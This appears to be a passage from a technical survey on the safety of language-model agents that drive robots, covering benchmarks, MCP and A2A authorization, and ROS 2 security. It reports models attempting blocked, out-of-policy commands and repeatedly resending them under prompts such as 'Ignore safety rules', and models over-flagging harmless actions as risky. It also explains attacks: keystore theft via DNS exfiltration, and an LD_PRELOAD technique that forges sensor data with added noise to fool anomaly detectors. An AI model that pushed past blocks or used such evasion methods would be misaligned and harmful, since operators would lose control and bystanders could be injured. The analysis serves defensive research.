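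These are not injury rates, since the benchmark's dangers include over-salting a dish and interrupting a church service. The main experiment also used only the harder tasks. On the other hand, the descriptions contained few distractions. When the researchers added between 2 and 64 irrelevant actions to 50 of the tasks, GPT-5-mini still found workable plans almost every time, but its rate of safe completion fell by 22.9 percentage points. A bridge that gives a model access to every function of a robot might have a similar effect.

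In *EMBGUARD*, Choi, Kwon and colleagues (2026) tested whether models can recognize actions that are dangerous only because of their surroundings, such as watering a plant above a power strip. They showed people and models photographs, each with a proposed action, and asked whether the action was risky. People were right in 85.6% of cases and GPT-5.1 in 55.5%, which is little better than guessing. The models' typical mistake was to call harmless actions risky. Gemini-2.5-Pro did so in 83.3% of the harmless cases, yet on the difficult DESPITE tasks about 26% of its own plans triggered a danger. The two tests differ in many ways, but a model that overestimates risk when judging actions may still produce dangerous plans.

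### Four models under the same limits

DESPITE checks plans without a robot. Cardenas, Arnett and colleagues (2026), in *ROSClaw*, connected four models to real robots and recorded what each one tried to do. ROSClaw is a plug-in that links OpenClaw, an open-source platform for running AI agents, to ROS 2. It handles a command in five steps:

1. A discovery node lists the robot's topics, services and actions. ROSClaw puts this list into the model's system prompt, along with the robot's speed limits.
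2. The model calls one of eight tools, which publish to a topic, read a topic, call a service, start an action, read a parameter, change a parameter, list the topics or fetch a camera image.
3. A validator compares the call with the robot's policy and either allows or blocks it.
4. An allowed call goes to the robot. If the validator blocks the call, the model receives the reason and can try something else.
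5. A log keeps the model's observation, the proposed call, the decision and the outcome, including for blocked calls.

The policy for the TurtleBot3 has an allowlist and two speed limits. The model may publish to `/cmd_vel`, send a destination to the navigation software, and read the camera, the laser scanner and the wheel-based position estimate. It may not call services or change parameters. An allowlist like this would prevent the model from using a switch such as the Go2's obstacle-avoidance function unless someone deliberately listed it. The speed limits of 1.0 metre per second and 1.5 radians per second apply only to direct velocity commands. When the model sends a destination, the navigation software chooses the speed.

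Even when the user has no bad intent, an agent can exceed its authorized scope by using a function just because it is available. Cardenas and colleagues state that ROSClaw's discovery of a robot's capabilities is "informational, not authorization", and they use an allowlist to define what the agent is permitted to do.

Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Llama 4 Maverick were tested on the TurtleBot3, the Unitree Go2 robot dog and the Unitree G1 humanoid. On the TurtleBot3, the models attempted 40 tasks ten times each. Twenty were ordinary tasks, such as moving forward one metre or patrolling between three points. Claude completed 97.5% of the simplest ordinary tasks and 74% of those with several steps, while Llama completed 83.8% and 46%.

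Ten other tasks were deliberately vague. Told to "shake and bake", an American expression for hurrying up, Claude rotated the robot back and forth, then drove it forward at 0.5 metres per second. GPT-5.2 moved it gently backwards and forwards, Gemini drove it in a spiral, and Llama sent it straight ahead for one second. All the trajectories in the paper stay within the speed limit, but a person standing beside the robot could not have predicted which way it would go.

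The last ten tasks pushed the models towards the limits with commands such as "Go as fast as you can" and "Ignore safety rules". The researchers counted a trial as an out-of-policy attempt if the validator blocked at least one call. The first three columns of figures give the percentage of such trials. The last two columns come from the TurtleBot3. Overspeed is the median ratio of requested speed to the limit in trials where the model requested a speed above the limit.

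| Model | TurtleBot3 | Go2 | G1 | Blocked calls per trial | Overspeed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 9 | 12 | 14 | 0.18 | 1.22 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 14 | 16 | 20 | 0.32 | 1.28 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 31 | 34 | 38 | 0.78 | 1.44 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 43 | 48 | 54 | 1.21 | 1.57 |

### How to read the blocked attempts

On the TurtleBot3, Llama's rate was 4.8 times and Gemini's 3.4 times that of GPT-5.2. The order of the four models was the same on all three robots, though the Go2 and G1 results rest on only 50 trials per model. Swapping models alone may therefore give the validator several times as much to stop. The difference between GPT-5.2 and Claude is small enough to be due to chance. Cardenas and colleagues treat the ranking as an illustration, because all four models are snapshots from early 2026.

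The figures do not measure how often a model misbehaves when its user wants nothing unsafe. An impatient but honest user might well say "go as fast as you can", but "ignore safety rules" is closer to a simple jailbreak. The 100 trials per model also repeat only ten commands, ten times each.

The rate also depends on more than the model. The researchers ran GPT-5.2 with the same commands and limits in ROSA, a similar system from NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, and varied whether the model could read the numerical speed limits. The validator enforced them either way.

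| System | Limits visible to the model | Limits hidden |
|---|---|---|
| ROSClaw | 9% | 12% |
| ROSA | 14% | 22% |

One model's rate ranged from 9% to 22% depending on the software around it. Telling the model its limits is an easy improvement, but it can't replace enforcing them.

The paper reports that ROSClaw intercepted 100% of out-of-policy actions. An action counts as out of policy only if the validator blocks it, so the rate is 100% by definition, and the measure would miss a harmful action that the policy allows. A model that drove a robot into somebody's legs at 0.9 metres per second would have no violations recorded, but a model that asked to call a harmless, unlisted service would have one. ROSClaw has an optional guard that blocks forward motion within 35 centimetres of an obstacle, but the authors say that general collision avoidance requires further layers.

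The log also shows that models sometimes kept trying after a refusal. In trials with at least one blocked call, GPT-5.2 averaged two such calls and Llama almost three. In the ordinary tasks, 19% of all failures occurred because the model kept sending a blocked command unchanged. ROSClaw had no limit on such repetition, although its developers plan to add one.

### Foam in the samples

An agent can follow every rule and still misdiagnose a failure. Researchers at the biotechnology company Genentech used Claude to automate the BCA assay, a standard test of how much protein a sample contains. Claude controlled a liquid handler, a robotic arm and a plate reader through the Model Hardware Standard, a specification for connecting agents to equipment. Some samples foamed and caused errors. According to Anthropic, which makes Claude and helped develop the standard, the researchers had to guide Claude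 to recognize that these were physical failures, which only a physical correction could fix, and not software bugs.

An agent can understandably mistake a physical problem for a software fault, because foam in a well and a fault in the driver might produce the same error message. Someone at the bench can tell the two apart at a glance. An agent that blames the software may rewrite a working script or run the step again, which uses up more of the sample. If it loosens the check that raised the error, the instrument may go on to record wrong concentrations without raising another.

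In *Towards the Harness of Embodied Agents*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) explain why diagnosing a robot's failures is harder than debugging a program. A computer command returns a code for success or failure when it finishes, often with a message that points to the cause. A gripper gives no such report when it closes, whether it is holding the cup or has missed it. Their system, Thea, lets a language model call a robot's abilities as tools and uses a separate evaluator to judge each manipulation by its physical result.

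Anthropic describes the Genentech case in one sentence, without saying how many errors there were or what Claude tried first, so we know that this kind of misdiagnosis happens but not how often. In the same announcement, QuEra, a maker of quantum computers, reports that an agent developed a controller that restores a laser to its required frequency 99.3% of the time without human help. A drifting laser produces a clear signal and software can correct it, but foam may produce no distinct signal, and someone may have to fix the problem by hand. Anthropic says that Claude's physical reasoning still needs expert oversight, which is a problem for laboratories that plan to leave their instruments running overnight.

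### Old readings, lost commands and wrong units

Other faults come from timing, lost messages or mismatched conventions, even when the model's plan is sound.

**Stale observations.** An agent chooses its next action from the last sensor reading, which may be out of date by the time it acts. In the ROSClaw experiments, a model took 1.3 to 2.3 seconds on average to produce its next call. If the camera shows an empty doorway and the model decides to drive through it, a person walking at one metre per second can cover up to 2.3 metres in that time and step into the robot's path. Faster messaging would hardly help, since rosbridge added only 5 to 10 milliseconds.

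Thea takes new readings before each of the model's decisions and measures the clearance around the robot again just before its base moves, because the earlier readings may be out of date by then. Even new readings miss anything the sensor doesn't cover, and Wang and colleagues list safety around people among the problems they have not solved.

**Lost commands.** Suppose an agent opens a valve to fill a tank, but the command to close it never arrives. The tank overflows even though the agent's plan was correct. A watchdog timer, which triggers a safe response when expected messages stop, can handle some of these cases. Its designer has to know which response is safe. In this example, stopping the agent's program would be unsafe because the valve would stay open.

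**Repeated commands.** If the reply to a command is lost, the agent may send the command again. Setting a heater to 37 degrees twice has the same effect as setting it once, but dispensing 5 millilitres twice doubles the dose. Commands that specify a final state are therefore safer to repeat than ones that specify a change.

An agent may also repeat an action because it wrongly concludes that the first attempt failed. Wang and colleagues calculate how often their evaluator would ask for another try. Let p be the chance that an attempt succeeds and α the chance that the evaluator judges it correctly. The chance of a retry is then

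r = p(1 − α) + (1 − p)α

The first term covers successes that the evaluator misclassifies as failures, and the second covers failures that it classifies correctly. With p = 0.85 and α = 0.9, the first term is 0.085, so the robot would repeat about one attempt in twelve even though it had already succeeded. The paper uses the formula to show that retries make long tasks more reliable, and it treats an unnecessary retry as another chance to succeed. That is reasonable when the task is opening a drawer that is already open, but when the task is adding a reagent, an unnecessary retry that succeeds causes an accident by adding a second dose.

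A model can send a command in the wrong units. For example, it might send a ROS base a turn rate of 90, meaning degrees per second, which the base would read as 90 radians per second, or about 14 revolutions per second. ROSClaw's limit would block that command. But if the model sent 1, meaning one degree per second, the base would turn at 57 degrees per second, which is within the limit. A speed limit catches only the unit errors that result in a speed above it. Some models also made cruder mistakes, such as putting text in a velocity field, which are easier to handle because a simple format check can reject them.

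**Wrong coordinate frames.** Every position is relative to some origin. Suppose a robot is at (6, 4), in metres, on a map whose origin is its charging dock. A user tells it to go one metre forward, and the model sends the destination (1, 0). That point is one metre ahead if measured from the robot, but if measured from the dock, it is 6.4 metres away from the robot, perhaps across a busy aisle. Both readings are valid and neither breaks a speed limit. Thea stores the name of the coordinate frame and the time of the last update with its description of the scene, so other software can convert a position or reject an old one.

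### Two agents and one machine

Two agents can each behave correctly and still cause an accident if they share a machine. Suppose one agent loads a plate into a liquid handler and then spends two seconds working out its next step. A second agent finds the instrument idle and starts its own run, which moves the deck while a robotic arm is still reaching in. Each agent checked that its action was safe, but the situation changed between the check and the action.

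Checking each command separately will usually miss a conflict between two agents, because both agents may be on the allowlist and both commands may be within every limit. Thea carries out physical actions one at a time, which prevents a single agent from contradicting itself but has no effect on a second agent that reaches the same machine through another bridge. The machine needs a record of which agent is using it, such as a lease, which gives one agent exclusive use for a limited period.

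The two agents may also have conflicting goals. If one agent opens a window to cool a room and another closes it to keep out dust, they may keep opening and closing it until someone notices or the motor wears out. A lease would make them take turns, but somebody would still have to decide which goal comes first.

### Safe steps in an unsafe order

Even without an attacker, a robot's plan can be dangerous as a whole although each step is harmless, which is the kind of plan PROTEA looks for. For example, a robot might put a metal spoon in a microwave and later switch the microwave on. *CAPSafe* (Farag, Stoyanchev and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models that recognize a dangerous action also avoid it during a longer task.

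The researchers first described a household scene and a single action to nine models and asked whether the action was safe. Then they asked the same models to write complete plans for 243 tasks, such as heating a slice of potato in a microwave. The average task took about 22 steps and involved 12 potential hazards. Some hazards arose during the task, such as a metal plate or an expired ingredient, while others were conditions the robot might leave behind, such as a stove still switched on. A text-based simulator carried out the plans and checked for hazards before each action and at the end. Every task had at least one safe solution.

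The table compares three of the models. The last two columns give the percentage of tasks that each model completed both successfully and safely, first with an ordinary prompt and then with the most effective combination of safe examples, written guidelines and a request to review the plan.

| Model | Unsafe single actions recognized | Safe success, ordinary prompt | Safe success, best prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
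| Gemini-3-pro | 99.2 | 35.8 | 78.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 96.4 | 25.9 | 63.8 |
| Qwen3-32B | 91.8 | 15.6 | 31.3 |

Part of the gap arises because a safe plan must avoid every hazard. If Qwen3-32B caught each of 12 hazards 91.8% of the time, independently of the others, it would avoid all of them in only 36% of tasks (0.918¹²). The actual figure with the ordinary prompt was close to that, at 28%. For Gemini, the same calculation predicts 91%, but only 37% of its plans were free of hazards. Gemini could evidently identify many hazards that it did not account for when planning. The comparison is slightly unfair because the question about single actions included a safety reminder and the ordinary planning prompt did not.

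The simulator gave the models a complete and accurate description of each scene, so none of the failures came from a blurred image or a hidden object. A working robot would face those errors too. Some of the hazards are minor, though. For example, a plan that ends with a cabinet open counts as unsafe. In 62% of the tasks that Gemini finished unsafely with the fullest prompt, the hazard was a condition like this that it left in place after reaching the goal.

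Asking a model to review its own plan removed some hazards but could also stop the plan from achieving its goal. For GPT-5-mini, the review raised the share of plans without a hazard from 60.9% to 70.0% but cut the share that achieved the goal from 79.8% to 60.9%. The share of tasks completed safely fell from 53.1% to 48.1%.

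## What do MCP, A2A and secure middleware protect?

Agent safety protocols differ in six main design choices:

- Where does the check sit? A velocity cap inside a bridge has no effect on a program that publishes to `/cmd_vel` by another route, whereas a limit in the motor controller applies to every sender.
- What can the check see? The verifier in Xie and Wei-Kocsis's experiment had the user's order and the robot's command, but no information about the room.
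- Who grants authority? A user may click "approve", or an owner may write an allowlist months in advance. A server may also issue an authorization token, a signed, expiring record that permits a stated action by a stated party.
- What exactly does the permission cover? "Use the robot" is much broader than "drive to bay 4 once, before noon, at no more than 0.3 metres per second".
- What happens on failure? A check fails closed if it refuses the action whenever it cannot finish. That suits a command to start a motor, but a command to close a valve should usually go through.
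- What record remains? A bridge's own log is poor evidence if an attacker controlled the bridge.

MCP and A2A are general-purpose protocols, and the MCP specification uses examples such as file permissions, weather reports and a shopping cart. The security extension for ROS 2 operates closer to the motors, but it protects messages between programs and does not check what those messages make the robot do.

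### MCP's access tokens

The July 2026 version of MCP is still current, and the project plans to publish the next one on 30 March 2027, according to Model Context Protocol's *A More Predictable Release Cycle for MCP* (2026).

Authorization is optional in this version of the Model Context Protocol. Under the protocol's *Authorization* (2026), a server that supports authorization and communicates over the web should follow a standard scheme. A server that communicates through STDIO, on the same computer as the host, should take its credentials from its environment instead of using the scheme. Access to a robot bridge that uses STDIO therefore depends mostly on who can run programs on that computer.

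The web scheme builds on OAuth 2.1, a framework that lets a user give one program limited access to another. It works as follows:

1. The client sends a request without a token. The server refuses it and points the client to a document that names its authorization server.
2. The client opens the authorization server's page in the user's browser, and the user approves the access.
3. The authorization server returns a code, which the client exchanges for an access token. The client must state which MCP server it wants the token for.
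4. The client attaches the token to every later request. The MCP server must check that the token is valid and that the authorization server issued it for this particular MCP server.

The last check matters when a host connects to several servers. A hostile weather service that receives a token from the client cannot use it to drive the robot, because the robot bridge must reject tokens meant for another server.

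A token carries scopes, which are named permissions such as `files:read`. A robot's owner could define `camera:read` and `base:drive`. The server may also determine the required scope from the arguments of a call, so a bridge could require one scope for speeds up to 0.3 metres per second and another for anything faster. The server may also omit a tool from the list it sends to a client whose token does not cover it. A bridge to the Unitree Go2 could hide the switch for obstacle avoidance from the model this way.

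Each server invents its own scope names, so a general-purpose client can't determine that `base:fast` is more dangerous than `files:read`. A scope also covers a type of action until the token expires, so one approval of `base:drive` could permit thousands of movements in places and situations the user never considered.

When a token lacks a required scope, the server should identify that scope, and a client acting for a user should then try to obtain a token with wider permissions. This is convenient for editing files. But when an agent operating a robot attempts something beyond its permissions, the attempt triggers a request to extend them, and the outcome depends on how carefully someone reads that request.

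### What MCP servers and clients must do

The table lists the main security duties from the *Tools* and authorization pages of the Model Context Protocol specification. In the specification, "must" marks a strict requirement, while "should" allows exceptions for good reasons.

| Duty | Who has it | Strength |
|---|---|---|
| Validate all tool inputs | Server | Must |
| Control access to tools | Server | Must |
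| Limit how often clients can call tools | Server | Must |
| Sanitize outputs | Server | Must |
| Reject tokens issued for other servers, if it uses authorization | Server | Must |
| Distrust tool annotations unless the server is trusted | Client | Must |
| Give a person the ability to refuse tool calls | Application | Should |
| Ask the user to confirm sensitive operations | Client | Should |
| Show the user a call's inputs before sending it | Client | Should |
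| Check results before passing them to the model | Client | Should |
| Set time limits for tool calls and log them | Client | Should |

As the table shows, the Model Context Protocol (MCP) specification includes some normative security requirements, although an Internet-Draft by Mohiuddin, a working document submitted to the internet's main standards body, claims it has none. Still, a client cannot verify from the messages alone that a server performs its duties. The November 2025 version of the specification required hosts to obtain explicit consent before any tool call, but acknowledged that the protocol itself could not enforce this.

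The duties are also vague. A server must validate its inputs, but the specification leaves the author to decide which inputs are dangerous. The ROS MCP Server's check that a message is not empty is validation of a kind. A tool's input schema allows a much stricter rule:

```json
{"type": "object",
 "properties": {
   "speed": {"type": "number", "minimum": 0, "maximum": 0.3}},
 "required": ["speed"],
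 "additionalProperties": false}
```

A server that enforces this schema rejects a call for 0.8 metres per second. It can return the rejection as a tool execution error, such as "value out of range", which the client should pass to the model so that it can correct the call and try again. This helps when the model has written a date in the wrong format, but with a robot it encourages the model to keep trying until a command produces movement. In the ROSClaw logs, some models resend a blocked command unchanged. The required rate limit would slow such a loop but not necessarily end it.

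Another MCP feature could let a separate firewall check calls before they reach the server. A server that communicates over the web can mark a parameter for the client to copy into the request's header, where network equipment can read it without reading the message body. The feature accepts text, whole numbers and true-or-false values, but not decimals. A firewall could therefore block a call that names the topic `/cmd_vel`, but it could not read a speed of 0.2 metres per second unless the bridge's author expressed it as 200 millimetres per second.

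### Can a client trust tool annotations?

A server can attach four hints about a tool's behaviour, called annotations. A client can use them to decide, for example, whether to show a confirmation dialog (Model Context Protocol, 2026). If the server omits a hint, its default value describes the worst case. The last column applies the hints to a tool that sends a velocity command.

| Annotation | What it describes | Default | Velocity tool |
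|---|---|---|---|
| `readOnlyHint` | Whether the tool leaves its environment unchanged | False | False, because the robot moves |
| `destructiveHint` | Whether a change can destroy something | True | Depends on what is in the robot's path |
| `idempotentHint` | Whether repeating the same call is safe | False | The speed stays the same, but the robot travels further |
| `openWorldHint` | Whether the tool deals with outside entities | True | Unclear, since the robot moves among people but receives no text from them |

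Justin Spahr-Summers, one of MCP's creators, asked during the original review how a client could use a flag it cannot trust. A malicious server can label a tool read-only and then delete the user's files. The project compromised by treating every annotation as a hint and requiring clients to distrust hints from untrusted servers. The post says annotations "aren't enforcement" and recommends network controls or sandboxing where a guarantee is necessary.

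Trust is a smaller problem when the robot's owner also wrote the bridge, because the owner has no reason to lie in the hints. Even then, a true-or-false value is too coarse for a movement whose danger depends on the situation. Many servers also omit the hints, clients differ in how strictly they apply the cautious defaults, and as of March 2026 no MCP client displayed annotations in its approval prompts.

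Five proposals for new annotations or similar features were open at that time. Some would help a client spot dangerous combinations of tools, such as tools that together can read private data, bring in untrusted content and send messages out. Once the agent has read untrusted content, a client could treat the session as tainted and require approval for risky actions from then on. This would work poorly on a robot with a camera, because even the first image may contain a planted note. Every session would be tainted almost immediately, and the operator would have to approve every movement.

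### Lost replies and missing records

In the July 2026 version, clients can no longer resume a stream if the connection breaks during a call, according to Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026). The request in progress is lost, and the client must send it again as a new request with a new identifier.

If the connection breaks after the robot has moved and the request is sent again, the robot may move a second time, because the bridge can't recognise the repeat from the request's identifier alone. TinyFish's *the protocol learned to stop and ask* quotes US National Security Agency guidance that idempotency, the property that makes a request safe to repeat, "is not directly enforced by MCP".

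A bridge developer can prevent a repeated request from moving the robot twice by using a handle, the kind of explicit identifier that replaced sessions in MCP. One tool would prepare the movement and return a handle such as `move_71`. A second tool would execute `move_71` only once. If the connection broke, the repeated request would contain the same handle, so the bridge would not repeat a movement the robot had already made. The specification describes handles only as guidance for developers, so a robot has this protection only if its bridge includes it.

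Servers can also pause a call to ask the user a question. A bridge could respond to "drive to bay 4" by asking whether the bay is clear, and the client would then send the original call again with the answer. The bridge must not start the robot moving before it asks, because it will receive the call twice.

The July 2026 version also removed the `ping` message, so a bridge cannot check through the protocol whether the agent is still running between calls. An engineer who wants the robot to stop when the agent crashes must add a separate signal.

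Logging is similarly limited. Clients should log tool calls, and the specification describes how programs can share a trace identifier, which would help an investigator match entries from the host, the bridge and the robot. But the specification does not require signed logs, so a compromised host could delete or rewrite its entries.

### What A2A checks

A2A authenticates agents to each other. Its first stable version, released in March 2026, added signed Agent Cards, according to the Agentic AI Foundation, which promotes open standards for agents. To sign a card, an agent's operator first puts it into a standard form, with fixed rules for field order and spacing, so that everyone who processes the same card gets the same sequence of characters. The operator then signs that sequence with a private key, and anyone with the matching public key can detect even a one-letter change.

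The signature proves who issued the card and that nobody has altered it since, but not that the agent can do what the card claims. The rogue agent that won every request by exaggerating its abilities could have signed its card correctly. A guide to the protocol from the Agentic AI Foundation recommends treating cards as untrusted input, because their text enters a model's context and the client uses it to determine where to send work.

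An early version of the A2A Protocol specification already required the receiving agent to authenticate every request, using the method specified in its card. The protocol supports several methods, including API keys, which are secret strings that the sender includes with each request. The pkg.go.dev documentation for the project's Go programming language library distinguishes "unauthenticated", which means that the sender has no valid credentials, from "permission denied", which means that the sender is known but may not perform the operation. Each agent's operator decides who may do what. In the warehouse, the fleet agent might accept any task from the planning agent because both belong to the same company.

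An agent can also discover during a task that it needs more credentials. It should then put the task into the `auth-required` state and explain what is missing. A fleet agent might do this when its robot carries a crate to a locked door. The task pauses, but the state doesn't record whether the robot is parked safely or blocking a corridor.

The final task states have the same gap. Google Cloud's *Package lf.a2a.v1* lists completed, failed, canceled and rejected as terminal, so a client can't subscribe to updates once a task reaches one of these states. A robot arm whose task has just been canceled may still be braking or holding a crate above the floor, and the client would need another task or channel to find out. The fleet agent itself reports when a task is completed, and A2A doesn't require independent evidence.

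### Why the core protocols cannot describe a machine

The table gives the closest feature in MCP and A2A for three physical properties.

| Property | Closest feature in MCP | Closest feature in A2A | What is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physical limit | A maximum value in a tool's input schema | Text in the Agent Card | A limit that changes with the robot's state or applies across several calls |
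| Exclusive use | A handle invented by the server | A task in the "working" state | A reservation that every agent and bridge recognises |
| Reversibility | `destructiveHint` | The "canceled" state | Whether anyone can undo the action, and how |

The schema's limit of 0.3 metres per second is the same whether the robot is in an empty corridor or beside a child. It also applies to only one argument of one tool. If a tool can dispense up to 5 millilitres per call into a 20-millilitre flask, five calls at the maximum would each pass validation but together overflow the flask.

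To give one agent exclusive use of a robot, a bridge could offer a `reserve_robot` tool that returns a handle and require that handle for every movement. An agent that used another bridge to the same robot would have no information about the reservation. In A2A, a "working" task shows that an agent has accepted a job, but not which machine it is using or whether anyone else may use that machine.

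Canceling a task can stop the remaining work, but it cannot remove a reagent already added to a flask. A client also cannot learn from the core of MCP or A2A whether a movement is easy to reverse or will ruin the sample.

MCP and A2A both allow extensions, and A2A lets an agent mark one as required. A client that sends a request without declaring support for a required extension receives an error. The makers of warehouse robots could agree on an extension for speed limits and reservations and have their agents require it. The agents would then reject older clients that lack the extension, but a client could still declare support and ignore the limits. The Lab Agent Protocol and several others instead put physical properties into the protocol itself.

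### Certificates and permissions in ROS 2

ROS 2 usually carries its messages over the Data Distribution Service (DDS), an industrial standard for exchanging data between programs. Programs discover each other by announcing themselves at known network addresses. DDS Security adds protection to this exchange, and the SROS 2 tools prepare the files it needs for a robot.

An administrator uses SROS 2 to create a keystore, a directory of keys and certificates. It includes a certificate authority, whose private key signs the identities of the robot's programs. The administrator then creates enclaves, which are sets of credentials and permissions, each used by one process or a group of processes. Nodes in the same process normally share an enclave, so a camera node in the bridge's process also gets the bridge's permission to drive.

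The protection has three parts:

- Authentication. When two programs meet, each presents its certificate and proves that it holds the matching private key. A program without a certificate from the robot's authority cannot join the protected exchange.
- Access control. A signed permissions file lists the topics to which an enclave may publish or subscribe.
- Encryption. The programs agree on secret keys, encrypt their messages and add a code that reveals any alteration on the way.

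A policy for an agent's bridge might look like this:

```xml
<enclave path="/bridge">
  <profiles>
    <profile ns="/" node="bridge">
      <topics publish="ALLOW"><topic>cmd_vel</topic></topics>
      <topics subscribe="ALLOW"><topic>odom</topic></topics>
    </profile>
  </profiles>
</enclave>
```

With this policy, the bridge can send velocities and read the position estimate, but it cannot publish forged laser readings. The policy format controls which channels a program may use, but the program can send any valid message on the channels it may publish to. The format has no field for a maximum speed.

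SROS 2 is off by default. To use it, the administrator must create the keystore and set environment variables, which are named settings that a program reads when it starts. One variable turns security on, and another determines what happens if a program's credentials are missing. In the default, permissive mode, the program starts without protection, so a mistyped keystore path could leave a whole robot unprotected while it appears to work normally. The `Enforce` setting prevents a program from starting without credentials, and anyone who relies on SROS 2 should choose it.

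Rosbridge's web connection needs separate protection. Rosbridge can have its own enclave, but DDS Security covers only its connection to other ROS 2 programs. Rosbridge publishes whatever arrives over the web connection under its own identity, so the rest of the robot will accept it.

### A permitted command that hits someone

Suppose a warehouse robot has all of this protection switched on. Its bridge requires an access token and caps the speed at 1.0 metre per second, and SROS 2 runs in `Enforce` mode. An operator asks the agent to fetch a crate. A worker is kneeling 1.5 metres in front of the robot, below the camera's field of view, so the agent treats the aisle as clear. It calls a tool that repeats a forward velocity command of 0.8 metres per second ten times a second for three seconds.

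That is 30 messages and 2.4 metres of travel. The robot reaches the worker after about 1.9 seconds, and every message passes every check.

| Check | What it confirmed | What it would have blocked |
|---|---|---|
| MCP access token | The client may use this bridge to drive | A token for another server |
| Input schema | The speed is a number no greater than 1.0 | A speed of 1.2 |
| User approval | The operator accepted the call | A call that the operator found suspicious |
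| SROS 2 authentication | The sender holds the bridge's private key | An unknown program on the network |
| SROS 2 permissions | The bridge may publish to `/cmd_vel` | The same program publishing laser readings |
| SROS 2 encryption | Nobody altered the message on its way | A changed velocity |

The same 30 messages would have been harmless if the worker had been in the next aisle. A check based only on the sender, the topic and the number would give the same result in both cases. The result would also be the same if a planted note or a backdoor had produced the call.

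SROS 2 can still help to prevent this accident if the administrator changes the permissions so that the bridge may publish only to a new topic, such as `/agent_cmd_vel`. A separate program reads that topic, checks each velocity against data from the robot's obstacle sensors and forwards the safe ones to `/cmd_vel`. Only this program and the navigation software may publish to `/cmd_vel`. The permissions do not check whether a command is safe, but they prevent a misled agent from bypassing the program that does. In this example, a laser scanner mounted near the floor would have to detect the worker whom the camera missed.

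### Stealing the keystore

SROS 2 depends on keeping its private keys secret. In 2025, Sakib, Martinez and colleagues demonstrated a way to steal them from the tool that creates them. *Cybersecurity of Teleoperated Quadruped Robots* (2026), a survey of attacks on robot dogs, describes how the attack works.

The attacker distributes a modified copy of the `sros2` command-line package. When an administrator installs it and creates a keystore or an enclave, the package produces the expected files but also sends the credentials to the attacker. It can hide them in DNS queries, which computers use to find the network address of a website. For example, it might look up a name that begins with part of a key and ends with a domain the attacker owns, and the query eventually reaches the attacker's server. Firewalls usually let DNS queries through because almost nothing on the internet works without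 them. A 256-bit private key takes only 64 hexadecimal characters, which fit into a single query.

With the stolen credentials, the attacker can run a program that impersonates one of the robot's nodes. The other nodes accept the program because its certificates are genuine. If the attacker also obtains the certificate authority's private key, they can sign new identities with any permissions. Replacing one node's credentials would not stop this, so the administrator would have to rebuild the whole keystore.

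The keys are stolen while someone is setting up the robot's security, before any protection is in place. An attacker still needs access to the robot's network to use them, and the demonstration is a proof of concept that does not measure how many administrators would install such a package. Creating the keystore on a computer without an internet connection would block the DNS route. Keeping the authority's private key off the robot would also limit what an intruder could steal later.

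*Credential Masquerading and OpenSSL Spy* (2019) describes a related weakness in DDS Security, which relies on OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, and assumes that the underlying operating system is secure. In the attack it describes, an adversary who replaces the library with an altered copy can steal a sensor's data, because the library handles the data before encrypting it.

### Genuine signatures on false data

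An attacker can also change the data before ROS 2 protects it, without tampering with the keys or libraries. In *Seeing is Not Believing*, Shen, Geng and colleagues (2026) used this method to take control of a robot arm while its operator's screen showed the arm doing its normal job.

They assume that the victim has installed a malicious package or container (a ready-made bundle of software). The attacker's code runs with ordinary user rights, has no administrator access or stolen credentials, and does not modify ROS 2.

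The attack uses `LD_PRELOAD`, a Linux environment variable that makes a program load a chosen library before any others. ROS 2 programs send messages through a function called `rcl_publish`. The attacker's library contains a function with the same name, so the program calls that one first. This function changes selected messages and passes them to the real `rcl_publish`. SROS 2 then authenticates and encrypts the altered messages as usual.

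To make the deception convincing, the library sends the robot's intended commands to the attacker's computer, where a simulated arm carries them out. The simulation's readings go back to the victim's computer and replace the real ones. Meanwhile, the attacker steers the physical arm with a keyboard. The software that plans the arm's movements also receives the false readings, so it continues its task.

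The researchers tested the attack on a Franka Emika arm with a pick-and-place task, 100 times with SROS 2 and 100 times without it. All 200 attempts succeeded, meaning that the arm performed unauthorized actions while the display showed normal execution. The arm reported its joint positions every 33 milliseconds, and the attack delayed each message by less than 3 milliseconds without losing any.

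A simulated arm is easy to recognise because its readings are too clean. A real arm vibrates slightly even when it stands still, and movement in one joint disturbs the others. Shen and colleagues therefore add a small disturbance to the simulated movement itself:

q(t) = q*(t) + δq(t)

Here q* is the simulated position of the joints and δq is a mixture of vibration, slow drift and occasional slips caused by friction. They calculate the velocities and forces from the combined movement q, so that all the readings agree. They then built four detectors and replayed the attack 100 times against each. The table gives the percentage of attacks that escaped detection as they added each part of the method.

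| What the detector checks | Raw simulation | With vibration | With linked joints | Full method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Readings stay within normal ranges | 97 | 98 | 98 | 98 |
| Velocity matches the change in position | 11 | 12 | 15 | 100 |
| Joints tremble together as in a real arm | 5 | 5 | 92 | 95 |
| Readings follow a natural pattern over time | 13 | 66 | 74 | 87 |

Three of the four detectors caught most of the attacks that used a raw simulation. But against the full method, a robot running all four would catch only 13% to 20% of attacks, depending on how much their detections overlap. The paper does not report how often the detectors raise false alarms on genuine readings, which an operator would need to know before using them.

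The attack has limits. A person standing beside the arm would see at once that it was doing something else, and a camera outside the attacker's control would show it too. The researchers also forged only a single image of the finished task, because producing convincing live video from several cameras was impractical. The 2019 work on OpenSSL had already shown that anyone who can run code inside a robot's control program can do a great deal of damage. The new result is that the attacker can also hide the damage from whoever checks the work remotely.

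That matters for language-model agents because they usually learn about a movement only through the bridge. Even a careful agent that reads the arm's position after each command would receive the false position and report success.

The attacker still has to get the malicious software onto the robot. Shen and colleagues examined 4,429 ROS-related containers on a public registry and found that about 4,400 came from outside the main verified publishers. These containers accounted for 7.6 million of 74.7 million downloads, or about 10%. They found no evidence that the containers were malicious, but many robot developers evidently run software from unverified publishers.

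They reported the attack to the ROS 2 developers and propose moving the signature to the sensor. A secure chip would sign each reading as the sensor takes it and add a counter that only goes up, so that later software could not forge readings or replay old ones. The malicious library could still change the commands to the motors, but the genuine readings would show what the arm was doing. The signature would cover only what reached the sensor, so if someone held a photograph in front of the camera, the chip would sign the image of that photograph.

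## What do protocols written for physical machines add?

MCP and A2A have no shared way to describe a machine's limits, reserve it for one agent or mark an action as irreversible. Since 2025, several groups have designed protocols and drivers that add some of these features, but few of the groups have tested theirs. The most detailed, the Lab Agent Protocol, had no working implementation when it came out in June 2026. Anthropic's Model Hardware Standard has run in several laboratories, but its specification is not public.

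### A signed description of the instrument

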